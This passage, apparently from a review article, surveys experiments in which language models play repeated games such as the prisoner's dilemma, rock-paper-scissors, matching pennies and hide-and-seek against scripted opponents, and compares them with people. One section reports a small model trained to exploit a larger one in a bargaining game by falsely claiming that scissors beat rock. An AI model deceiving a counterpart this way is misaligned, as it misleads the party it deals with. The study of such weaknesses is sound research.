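| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

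GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini in all three fields, which supports the claim that the models have different styles. The rates themselves are much less stable. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated three times as often in the field of language models as in the field of scripts, although the prompt and the chance of ending were the same. A model may respond differently to one defection after a long run of cooperation than to the fourth defection in seven rounds, but the fingerprint counts both as the same situation. How often each kind occurs depends on the opponents, so the fingerprint partly reflects the field.

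Some of the rates are also based on very few moves. At 75%, Gemini's fingerprint has a cooperation rate of zero in all four situations. Gemini cooperated in about 30 of its roughly 1,380 moves in that tournament, and only a quarter of rounds were followed by another. The zeros for the two situations in which it had just cooperated therefore come from about eight decisions in total.

The models also wrote a short rationale before each move. In a sample of about 3,200, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 95% of rationales and the OpenAI models in 76%. These figures count only cases where the two language models that labelled the text agreed. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning determines the move, and their best evidence is one of Gemini's mistakes. In a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated the average length as four rounds instead of 1.33,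 and it cooperated. Cooperating would have been the right choice against tit-for-tat if the match had averaged four rounds, so the move fits the miscalculation. One case isn't enough to prove their claim, and the correlations they report elsewhere could also arise if the same tendency produced both the rationale and the move.

Other researchers ask the model for a complete strategy before play begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models write a strategy in words under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral instruction, and the experimenters turn it into a Python program that plays matches of 1,000 rounds. Anyone can then run the program against new opponents without querying the model again. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the design with four newer models. When the starting population was deliberately uneven,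 strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash led to a mainly aggressive population in up to 77% of runs. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini led to a cooperative population in 70% of runs under one way of prompting. This matches the contrast between Google's and OpenAI's models that Payne and Alloui-Cros found, though the strategies here were fixed in advance.

### Replacing the script during a game

In all these tournaments, each script keeps its rule for the whole match. An experimenter can instead switch scripts partway through, for instance from tit-for-tat to ALLD after round 50. A constant opponent shows how quickly an agent forms a belief when it starts with none. But once the agent has settled on a way of playing, its moves look the same whether it is still weighing new evidence or has stopped using it. Switching scripts distinguishes these cases by showing how quickly the agent revises a belief it already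 holds.

How quickly a player should adjust to a change of strategy depends on whether its assumptions allow for one. Suppose a program cooperates at random 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time after that, and the experimenter asks for a prediction before each move. One Bayesian player assumes that the rate is fixed at either 80% or 20%. Each cooperation multiplies its odds in favour of 80% by four, and each defection divides them by four. After 40 cooperations and 10 defections, the odds are 4 to the power 30 to one. It takes about another 50 rounds for them to return to even.

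A second player assumes a 1% chance in each round that the program changes from one rate to the other. After a long run of cooperation, its odds in favor of the more cooperative rate level off at about 297 to one, and three defections in a row bring them below even. Both players reason correctly from their assumptions, but the first takes about 50 rounds to change its prediction and the second may take three. A comparison between people and models is therefore fair only if both were told the same thing about whether the opponent might change.

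Some changes are also invisible to the agent. If tit-for-tat replaces ALLD and continues from the existing log, an agent that keeps defecting will see only defection. With 50 rounds left, it will earn 50 points. An agent that tries cooperating at once loses a point in the first of those rounds, but restores cooperation and can earn 149. The agent that keeps defecting has no evidence with which to revise its belief, so its failure is that it didn't experiment. If the experimenter instead starts tit-for-tat afresh, its opening cooperation reveals the change.

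The usual measure of detection is a lag, the number of rounds between the change and the point where the agent's moves fit the new script. The experimenter has to decide how long the new pattern must last, since one matching move may be luck. The lag also needs a baseline, because a fixed rule can adjust quickly without holding any belief about its opponent. When the opponent changes from tit-for-tat to ALLD, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once more and then defects to the end. GRIM adjusts just as fast, but it would also defect to the end after one accidental defection by a cooperative opponent. Games in which the opponent defects once and then carries on as before would show whether a quick agent has detected a change or is overreacting.

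The 2025 tournament against 240 classical strategies included opponents that changed strategy in mid-game. The experimenters report that language models performed about as well as the best-known classical strategies, sometimes better, and responded to a change of script within a few rounds, at least as quickly as people. This lag shows that the models were using the recent part of the log. It doesn't show that they had identified the first script and then revised that identification, because tit-for-tat responds to a change after one round without identifying its opponent's strategy.

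Comparing models with people is also complicated because a model may have every earlier move in its prompt, while a person has to remember them. Cooperation rates can't replace the lag as a measure. If models cooperate more than people when the opponent changes strategy, as they did in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, they may have noticed the change late, or noticed it and kept cooperating. Asking for a prediction before each move, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4, would help distinguish these two explanations.

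## Rock-paper-scissors against patterned programs, with people for comparison

Asking an agent for its prediction helps separate what it expects from what it values. Another way is to choose a game in which its values matter less, such as rock-paper-scissors. The game is zero-sum, so an agent can't help its opponent without hurting itself by the same amount. Success is also easy to measure, because a player who throws at random wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. A player who wins much more often must be making moves that fit some regularity in the opponent's play.

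In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) studied how people adapt to 15 programmed opponents in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues used their data and, in November and December 2025, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, play against the same programs. Each game lasts 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss in each round.

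These payoffs are not zero-sum, because the winner gains more than the loser loses, but kindness is still an unlikely reason for losing. If an agent values each of the opponent's points *w* times as much as its own, a win is worth 3 − *w* and a loss is worth 3*w* − 1. The agent prefers to lose only if *w* is above 1, which means it cares more about the opponent's score than its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with ALLC, a *w* above 2/3 was enough to make it cooperate.

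### Programs that follow a rule and programs that learn

Seven of the programs are non-adaptive. They follow a rule in 90% of rounds. The table shows what six of them tend to do after the player's paper beats their rock.

| Program's rule | Likely next move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Play what beats its own last move | Paper | Scissors |
| Play what loses to its own last move | Scissors | Rock |
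| Copy the player's last move | Paper | Scissors |
| Play what beats the player's last move | Scissors | Rock |
| After a win, repeat; after a loss, play what beats its last move; after a tie, play what loses to it | Paper | Scissors |
| After a win, play what beats its last move; after a loss, play what loses to it; after a tie, repeat | Scissors | Rock |

Three of the rules lead to paper here and three to scissors, so the player needs several rounds to tell them apart. The first program cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and the best reply is always the move that loses to the program's last one. The best reply to the copier is the move that beats the player's own last one, so the player cycles through the three moves in the same order.

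A player who knows the rule wins 90% of rounds. If the program splits its departures from the rule evenly between the other two moves, that player averages 2.65 points per round, or 795 per game. A random player averages 200 points per game.

The seventh rule is much harder to find because the program's next move depends on both the last result and how the program last changed its move. That makes nine situations, each with its own response, and 19,683 possible rules of this form. Each situation comes up about 33 times on average in 300 rounds, so a player who kept separate counts for all nine could learn the rule.

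The other eight programs, which come from an earlier study, *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adapt by counting patterns in the player's moves. One of them tracks whether the player tends to repeat a move, switch to the one that beats it, or switch to the one that loses to it. Suppose the player has usually switched to the move that beats their last one, and has just thrown rock. The program predicts paper and plays scissors. A player who works this out can win by repeating rock, but each repeat adds to the program's count of repeats, so the tactic eventually stops working.

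### Winning by habit, and losing by a wrong theory

An agent can sometimes win out of habit, without detecting its opponent's pattern. An agent that always cycles through rock, paper and scissors beats the copier in 90% of rounds without ever looking at the log. It wins only 5% of rounds against the program that plays what beats the agent's last move, because most rounds are ties. Against the first two programs in the table, it wins about a third of rounds. Its average over these four programs is 40%, which is above chance.

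In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the seven non-adaptive programs. When GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning, it beat only the copier and did no better than chance against the rest. A cycling habit would produce the same results, so this win is weak evidence that GPT-4o had noticed the copying.

An agent with a wrong theory of its opponent can do worse than chance. Cross and colleagues also put GPT-4o inside Hypothetical Minds, a system that has the model propose rules for the opponent, scores each rule by its predictions and acts on the best one. The agent won 74% to 77% of rounds against simple rules, but often mistook the copier for the program that plays the move that beats the player's last one. After throwing rock, an agent with this theory expects paper and throws scissors, but the copier throws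 rock and wins. An agent that kept acting on the theory would lose about 90% of rounds, far more than one that ignored the log.

When Cross and colleagues gave the system a written description of each program's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. GPT-4o could mostly use a rule it was given, so its main difficulty was finding the right one.

Partly correct theories can fail too. An agent might face the fifth program in the table but believe it is facing the first. While the agent is winning, the two programs behave alike. Then the program departs from its rule and happens to win a round. It now repeats its winning move, which beats the agent's usual reply, so the agent keeps losing until the next departure. Ties persist in the same way. In the long run, the agent wins, loses and ties a third of the time each, as a random player would, but in streaks that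 last ten rounds on average.

Habits are especially hard to rule out with only two scripts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models from 2024 and early 2025. One of its programs repeats its move after a loss, so the player can win again by repeating theirs. The other switches after a loss to the move that beats its last one, so the player has to switch to the move that beats their own last one to keep winning. People won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against the first program and 2.0 more against the second. On average, the models lost 6.4 more rounds than they won against the first program and won 4.5 more than they lost against the second.

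People often repeat a winning move, which is the best reply to the first program. If, after a win, a model tends to switch to the move that beats the one it just played, that habit would help it against the second program and hurt it against the first. Zheng and colleagues take the results as a sign that models adapt less well than people, but different habits could also explain the results. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, lost 20 more rounds than it won against the first program.

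### How people and models compared

Cross and colleagues report that people had win rates between 57.9% and 66.5% against the four simplest rules. Their win rates fell to 41.3% and 39.7% against the two rules that depend on the last result. Their win rate against the seventh program was 34.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the non-adaptive programs, though less often than a player who knew the programs' rules. They gained most against the two programs whose rules depend on the last result, where GPT OSS 120B stayed near chance. None of the four models could exploit the seventh program.

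The three stronger models also reached their best win rate sooner than people. By the end of the game, people were winning at a similar rate, so much of the models' advantage came from the early rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models identify patterns much more rapidly. However, the models had the complete log in every prompt, while people had to rely on memory. The prompt also told the models to "consider the opponent's strategy", whereas people knew that the strategy was fixed. An experimenter could test how much the log matters by showing it to people or shortening it for the models.

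GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the game went on. The non-adaptive programs play the same way throughout, so the decline must come from the agent. Wang and colleagues suspect it handles long logs badly. If so, showing it only the last 20 or 30 rounds should stop the decline.

All the players did worse against the adaptive programs. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of rounds and would have done better by throwing at random. The other three models won slightly more than a third.

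### Progress since the first tests

The results for the stronger models differ sharply from those in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which had models play against four simple patterns for ten rounds. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play. GPT-4 picked up some patterns but still did worse than people. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a significant advance in ability between the two generations of models.

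The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a slow learner can look random over ten rounds and still win most of a 300-round game. But longer games can't fully explain the better results. GPT-4o also stayed near chance against most of Brockbank and Vul's programs when it answered directly. Reasoning before each move probably explains part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues left the models' default reasoning switched on, though the results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT OSS 120B show that reasoning isn't enough on its own. The comparison is evidence of a real improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, but it doesn't show how much came from better models and how much from letting them reason. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

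### Programs that predict the players

To learn how players chose their moves, which win rates don't show, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score rewarded accuracy and simplicity. For people and for each model, they picked the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best.

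Accuracy is roughly the probability that the program assigns to the move the player actually makes. Random guessing scores one third, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. For every kind of player, AlphaEvolve's programs predicted moves better than a standard model from behavioural game theory.

Each chosen program keeps two tables. The opponent table counts the opponent's past moves to predict the next one. The value table estimates how much each of the player's own moves is worth. The programs differ in the size of these tables and in whether they also learn from moves the player didn't make.

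| Program fitted to | Entries in opponent table | Entries in value table | Learns from moves not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 27 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 9 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |

An opponent table with three entries records only how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. Against a program that cycles through all three, these counts are about equal and don't help predict its next move. A table with nine entries records which move tends to follow which, which soon reveals the cycle. With 27 entries, the prediction can depend on the opponent's last two moves.

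Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models win more because they keep larger opponent models than people do. The last column of the table points to another possible reason. When a player throws paper and beats rock, the program for people updates only the value of paper, while the program for Gemini also records that scissors would have lost and rock would have tied. The Gemini program therefore learns about all three moves each round instead of one, which could also explain why Gemini settled sooner.

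The value table with 27 entries covers each of the player's moves after every combination of moves in the last round. That is enough to learn a best reply to each of the six rules in the earlier table, so the program for people could in principle beat all six. The seventh rule depends on the last result and the opponent's last two moves. None of the fitted tables combines all of these, which is consistent with every player failing against that rule.

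The exact sizes are less certain than the table suggests. The programs fitted to the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's play almost equally well, with accuracies differing by at most 0.017. An opponent table with nine entries may therefore describe GPT-5.1 nearly as well as one with 27. Wang and colleagues, who all worked for Google during the study, also warn that the programs are hypotheses and not true accounts of how the players decide. Two different procedures can make the same predictions.

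The program fitted to people also describes an average over many individuals and may not match any one of them. A stronger test would use a new scripted opponent against which two candidate programs predict different moves, and check which prediction is correct. None of the fitted programs allows for an opponent that models the player in return, and other games test that kind of reasoning more directly.

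### Exploiting a script and being hard to exploit

A program that predicts a player's next move can also be used to beat that player. The games so far mostly measure how well an agent exploits an opponent, and much less how well an opponent could exploit the agent. Exploiting an opponent can even make an agent easier to exploit. The best reply to the copier is to cycle through rock, paper and scissors, which wins 90% of rounds but would lose every round to an opponent that expected the cycle. Random play avoids this risk but wins only a third of rounds against the copier.

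The adaptive programs partly test this, since they look for patterns in the agent's moves. But each looks for only one kind of pattern, and an agent may have others. A more demanding test fits the opponent to the particular agent's choices.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, did this with six newer models in a version of matching pennies, where the Row player wants the two choices to match and the Column player wants them to differ. The table gives Row's payoff first, then Column's. Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8.

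| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns an average of 2 − *p* from Left and 1 + *p* from Right. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, so Row should play Top half the time to avoid being predictable, however large *k* is. By the same reasoning, Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*.

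Foster ran each prompt many times, and each run was a single game in a fresh conversation. With reasoning on and *k* at 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies, much as people do in the experiment that Foster took the game from. A Column player who always answered with Right would earn at least 1.95 per game, 30% more than the 1.5 earned at equilibrium.

When *k* was 2, the models' choices followed the order of the options, although they looked balanced overall. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Gemma 4 chose the action the prompt listed first. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so it chose Top 50% of the time, but an opponent that knew the order could have predicted every choice.

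The models often worked out the equilibrium. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies and 12 of Qwen3.8's from the games with larger *k*. In every one, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then gave reasons for picking one particular action.

To measure exploitability, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half. He used one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. He also gave the models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how much more the fitted opponent earned than it would at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

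| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Nemotron's high figure comes partly from its play as Column. With *k* at 8, it should choose Left in 12.5% of games but chose it in 46.9%. A Row player who always chose Top would earn an average of 4.28 against it, compared with 1.875 at equilibrium.

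With the tool, the gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two models may still have been exploitable, because Foster's confidence bounds include gains of up to 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna for an opponent that knew their exact choice probabilities.

The tool only helps a model that chooses to use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions when *k* was 2, but in only 7% when *k* was larger and one action looked more attractive. In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use, and all six followed them closely with the tool. Their remaining weakness in the game was therefore mostly in choosing a strategy rather than carrying it out.

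Without the tool, the models didn't choose randomly even when shown their earlier choices. Foster asked them to choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, and five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would be extremely unlikely if the choices were independent. A counting program like Brockbank and Vul's would quickly find such a pattern.

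Foster's opponents could learn from many replies to the same prompt before choosing an action, and the model had no chance to respond. An ordinary opponent might lack these advantages. Foster also chose this analysis after reading the replies. The gains are therefore better evidence that the models are predictable than that an opponent would find this weakness during a single match.

### An opponent trained against one model

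Dewey and colleagues trained a network to beat their Liar's Poker program, and an experimenter can also train one to beat a language model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a frozen copy of GPT OSS 120B set to low reasoning effort.

Their game, Trust-and-Split, is a bargaining game that uses rock, paper and scissors to decide how much each player values the coins they are dividing. Each player receives one of the three as a private hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more coins in total than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Together they earn the most if they reveal their hands honestly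 and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit GPT OSS 120B, and its lead then grew. Piche and colleagues found the same trend in an average over three training runs, and a similar one in a single run against GPT-5 nano. One of the small model's tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and that GPT OSS 120B should ask for fewer. GPT OSS 120B accepted the claim. This weakness is different from a failure to randomise, and rock-paper-scissors programs could not have revealed it because they don't send messages.

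Piche and colleagues then trained new models against agents they had taught to return cooperation and punish greed. The new models learned to cooperate because they couldn't earn more by exploiting these agents. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one training method, and a model trained another way might still find a weakness in the same agents.

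## Hide-and-seek: separating payoff, prediction and belief

The counting programs in the rock-paper-scissors experiments look for patterns in the agent's moves but don't model how the agent chooses them. Psychologists have written programs that do, to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014) had people play hide-and-seek against such programs, and *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) did the same with language models. These programs store their estimates as numbers, so an experimenter can look up a program's estimates before each move and compare them with what the agent reports.

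### Two hiding places and six opponents

In each round, the hider and the seeker simultaneously choose one of two actions, which can be pictured as picking a tree or a wall. The seeker earns 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. In the main live tests, an agent plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against each program in each role. Choosing by coin toss averages 0 points per match against any opponent, and winning every round scores 50. An average of −13 means the agent won 37% of rounds.

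The prompt contains the rules and the log, but doesn't identify the opponent. Three of the six programs are simple. The biased random program favours one action with a fixed probability. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned and favours the better one. WSLS repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss.

The other three programs, which come from a Python package called tomsup, model the other player to a set depth:

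- The depth-0 program estimates how likely the agent is to choose each action, giving more weight to recent rounds.
- The depth-1 program assumes that the agent is a depth-0 learner and calculates what such a learner would do next.
- The depth-2 program allows for an agent of depth 0 or depth 1, and updates the probability of each after every round.

### How the depth-0 and depth-1 programs update

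Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, give the equations. The depth-0 program stores two numbers. The first, μ, is the log-odds that the agent will choose the tree, so the probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−μ). The second, *v*, measures how uncertain μ is. After each round the program calculates:

- new *v* = 1 / (1/(*v* + volatility) + *p*(1 − *p*))
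- new μ = μ + new *v* × (*a* − *p*), where *a* is 1 if the agent chose the tree and 0 if it chose the wall

The volatility setting reflects how quickly the agent's habits might change, and a higher value makes the program learn faster.

Suppose the program is hiding, with μ = 0, *v* = 1 and a volatility of 0.135. The agent looks behind the tree in round 1. The new *v* is 1/(1/1.135 + 0.25), or 0.88, and μ rises to 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. The program's estimate of *p*, the probability that the agent chooses the tree, is now 61%. Its expected gain from hiding behind the wall instead of the tree is 2(2*p* − 1), or 0.43 points. A setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses the worse action. At a temperature of 0.37, it hides behind the wall with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.43/0.37)), or about 76%.

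The depth-1 program runs the same calculation for an imagined seeker, who tracks where the program has been hiding. If the program hid behind the wall in round 1, this seeker puts the chance that it will hide there again at 61%. The program isn't given the seeker's volatility or temperature, so it estimates both from the agent's moves. Suppose, for simplicity, that it considers only two seekers, equally likely at first and with the same volatility as before. A consistent seeker, with a temperature of 0.37, would look behind the wall 77% of the time, and an erratic one, with a temperature of 2, would look there 55% of the time. The average is 66%, so the program will probably hide behind the tree.

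The table continues the example with a log in which the agent looks behind the tree three times and the program hides behind the wall three times.

| Before round | Depth 0: agent will choose the tree | Depth 0: hides behind the wall | Depth 1: seeker is the consistent type | Depth 1: agent will choose the wall | Depth 1: hides behind the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
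| 2 | 61% | 77% | 50% | 66% | 15% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 34% | 69% | 11% |
| 4 | 73% | 93% | 13% | 66% | 15% |

Given the log before round 4, an agent should look behind the wall if it faces the depth-0 program and behind the tree if it faces the depth-1 program, although a depth-1 program would rarely produce this log. The agent's repeated choice of the tree also contradicts the depth-1 program's assumption about the agent. The program can only respond by raising the probability that the seeker is erratic, because its model doesn't include seekers who ignore the log or reason more deeply.

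### Five steps and three tests

Xie and colleagues divide each round into a chain of steps. The agent reads the history, predicts the opponent's next move, works out the best reply for its role, acts, and receives a payoff. The result is then added to the history.

A good payoff doesn't show that the earlier steps went well, or that they happened at all. For example, the seeker can choose the best place to look even if its forecast is inaccurate. If the program will hide behind the wall with probability 93%, the seeker will look there whether it forecasts 55% or 99%.

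A single step can also fail while the others work. In one archived set of games, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, had to write down its forecast, the best action and its final choice. The best action it named fitted its forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 as seeker. It always played the action it had named, so the errors arose in working out the best action from the forecast.

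Xie and colleagues use three tests to separate payoff, prediction and belief. The first measures the agent's payoff in live play. In the second, the agent reads a recorded log and estimates the probability of the opponent's next move, and the experimenters compare this estimate with the actual probability. Because the log is fixed, all agents see the same evidence and a bad answer can't change the next round. The third test adds normally hidden information to the prompt, such as the opponent's type and settings or its current belief about the agent.

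### Live scores and the coin-flipper's zero

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Against the depth-2 program, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged −4.9 points per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1.

More reasoning effort didn't consistently improve results either. As hider against the same program, GPT-OSS-20B won 48.4% of rounds at low effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high. At medium effort it averaged −3.0 points (95% confidence interval −5.4 to −0.5). Gemma 4 31B won 31.4% of rounds without extended thinking and 48.2% with it. With thinking, it averaged −1.8 points (−4.5 to 0.8). The two Gemma runs used different software, so the improvement may not be due to thinking. In 30 of the 1,000 decisions with thinking, the model's reply was incomplete and the software played a random move instead.

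None of these agents did better than a coin-flipper. The depth-2 program exploits predictable play, so an agent that improves from a heavy loss to about zero may only have become harder to predict. This also applies to gains from training. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on past games in which each decision was labeled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Before this training, it averaged −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider against the depth-2 program. Afterwards, the averages were +2.3 and −1.2. A coin-flipper's average over 20 matches would fall between about −3.1 and +3.1 in 95% of experiments, so neither trained result is clear evidence that the model could predict the program. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model averaged +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

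Another version of Qwen2.5-7B shows that a high score against one script can mean little. Xie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the opponent's move and replying correctly.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Depth 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 (−12.4 to −4.7) | −17.5 (−20.3 to −15.0) |

The archive has no matching scores from before the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the success against WSLS came from that training. But an agent can beat WSLS in this game without modeling its opponent. When the agent is the seeker and has just looked behind the tree, the program will be behind the wall in the next round. If the program was behind the tree, it lost and moves to the wall, and if it was already behind the wall, it won and stays. When the agent hides, the program always looks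 where the agent last hid. In either role, the agent therefore wins exactly when it picks a different spot from the round before.

If WSLS follows its rule without error, a player who alternates wins every round after the first. By the same reasoning, the score of +38.3 means the trained model switched in about 88% of rounds. In one archived run against WSLS, the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches, the total for an alternating player who loses the first round. Foster's test with two letters showed that many models tend to alternate.

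Xie and colleagues sometimes asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's average against the depth-2 program by 9.0 points as hider (3.9 to 14.1) but only 1.7 as seeker (−1.2 to 4.5). Against WSLS, the same request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points as seeker (22.9 to 30.4) and 31.9 as hider (29.6 to 34.0). A habit of alternating when answering directly might also explain this drop, because the model would lose heavily if it instead began to work out its replies and got them wrong. Other differences may have contributed, because the open models' scores with and without the request came from separate runs with different prompts. One prompt for hiders also mistakenly asked for the opponent's next "hiding action".

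### Why forecasts need a constant baseline

Xie and colleagues score reported probabilities by their squared difference from the true ones, averaged over all decisions. A program's belief about the agent often stays close to 50%, so an agent that always answers "50%" without reading the log has a small error. Even with an error as small as 0.016, an agent's reports are useful as probabilities only if that is smaller than the constant answer's error.

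The fine-tuned Qwen model failed this test. Xie and colleagues used the version that had learned to write down its predictions, which had also improved in live play. Its reports of the program's belief had an error of 0.0161, compared with 0.0105 for the constant. Training had reduced the error in its forecasts of the program's next move from 0.168 to 0.131, but the constant's error was 0.052. The test used six histories of ten rounds, too few for firm conclusions. Xie and colleagues also could not fully confirm that this was the same trained model that had played the live games.

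An agent can do worse than the constant and still have learned something about its opponent. Suppose the program's belief alternates between 60% and 40%, and the agent reports 80% and 20%. The agent always gets the direction right, but its error is 0.04 and the constant's is 0.01. In the hide-and-seek game, these reports would still lead to the best action every time, so direction is worth checking as well as error.

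One model trained by reinforcement learning failed on both. Its reward depended on giving accurate probabilities and on keeping its forecast, best reply and final action consistent. In new games these agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts had a larger error than the constant (0.117 compared with 0.078) and were negatively correlated with the true probabilities (−0.21).

Training Qwen2.5-7B directly on the true probabilities worked much better, at least when the prompt also gave the opponent's type and settings. In 60 test matches, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant. But on a new set of matches, removing this information from the prompt raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

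Xie and colleagues then continued the training in two ways, with the same examples and number of updates. One model always received the opponent's details, and the other received them half the time. When neither had the details, the second model's error was 0.034 and the first's was 0.049, a difference of 0.016 (0.011 to 0.021). The second model did better against the depth-1 and depth-2 programs and worse against depth 0. The results were too uncertain to establish that it beat the constant against depth 2. Each method had only one training run, and neither model has played live games, where its choices would affect the opponent's next move.

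### Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's belief

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, also had trouble inferring an opponent's belief from the log. Across 24 recorded matches, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant. Asking for a belief before each forecast changed the forecast error from 0.064 to 0.059, but the interval for the change runs from a reduction of 0.015 to an increase of 0.008. A predictor trained on separate games reached 0.019 from the same logs, so the logs contain useful information that GPT-5.4 did not use, although the predictor had the advantage of being trained on this task.

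Xie and colleagues then put a belief into the prompt. Given its own earlier estimate, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%). Given the program's actual belief, it chose the best action in 52 (96.3%), and its expected loss per round fell by 0.19 points (0.11 to 0.27). The correct belief also beat beliefs copied from other matches by 0.30 points per round (0.20 to 0.39), so the gain came from the belief's content, not just from having a number in the prompt.

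If a hiding program predicts a 73% chance that the agent will choose the tree, it will probably hide behind the wall, so the agent should look there. GPT-5.4 could make this inference reliably, but a simple rule about directions would do the same. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and the model wasn't playing live.

GPT-5.4 could also carry out the full update when Xie and colleagues gave it the equations. It calculated the next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, starting each time from its own earlier calculations. Its main difficulty was therefore inferring the belief from the log without the rule. Cross and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o's play against rock-paper-scissors programs.

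### Inferring depth from choices

Researchers can also study beliefs by fitting mathematical models to a player's choices instead of asking for a report, as those who work with animals must. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) had 39 primates from seven species look for fruit in a zookeeper's left or right hand, while a program chose the hand. The animals beat the biased random program and tended to lose to the depth-0 and depth-1 programs. A simple depth-0 learner would show this pattern, but so could a player who models the zookeeper's beliefs and assumes that the zookeeper wants to help. Species with larger brains earned less on average, so a higher score did not mean more sophisticated reasoning.

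*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) applied this method to people and to language models tested between August and October 2025. In its first game, the inspection game, an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or doesn't. The employee earns more by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking otherwise. The tested player was the employee for 150 rounds, against a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own moves would affect the employee's expectations.

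Sohail and colleagues fitted four rules to the employees' choices. In the simplest, the employee works with a fixed probability, and in the second, it learns only from its own rewards. In the third, fictitious play, it predicts the employer's move from past moves. In the fourth, influence play, it also accounts for how its own moves affect the employer, which Sohail and colleagues count as depth 2. They also prompted some models to predict the employer's move before each choice.

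| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions | Best-fitting rule, prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance | Influence play |

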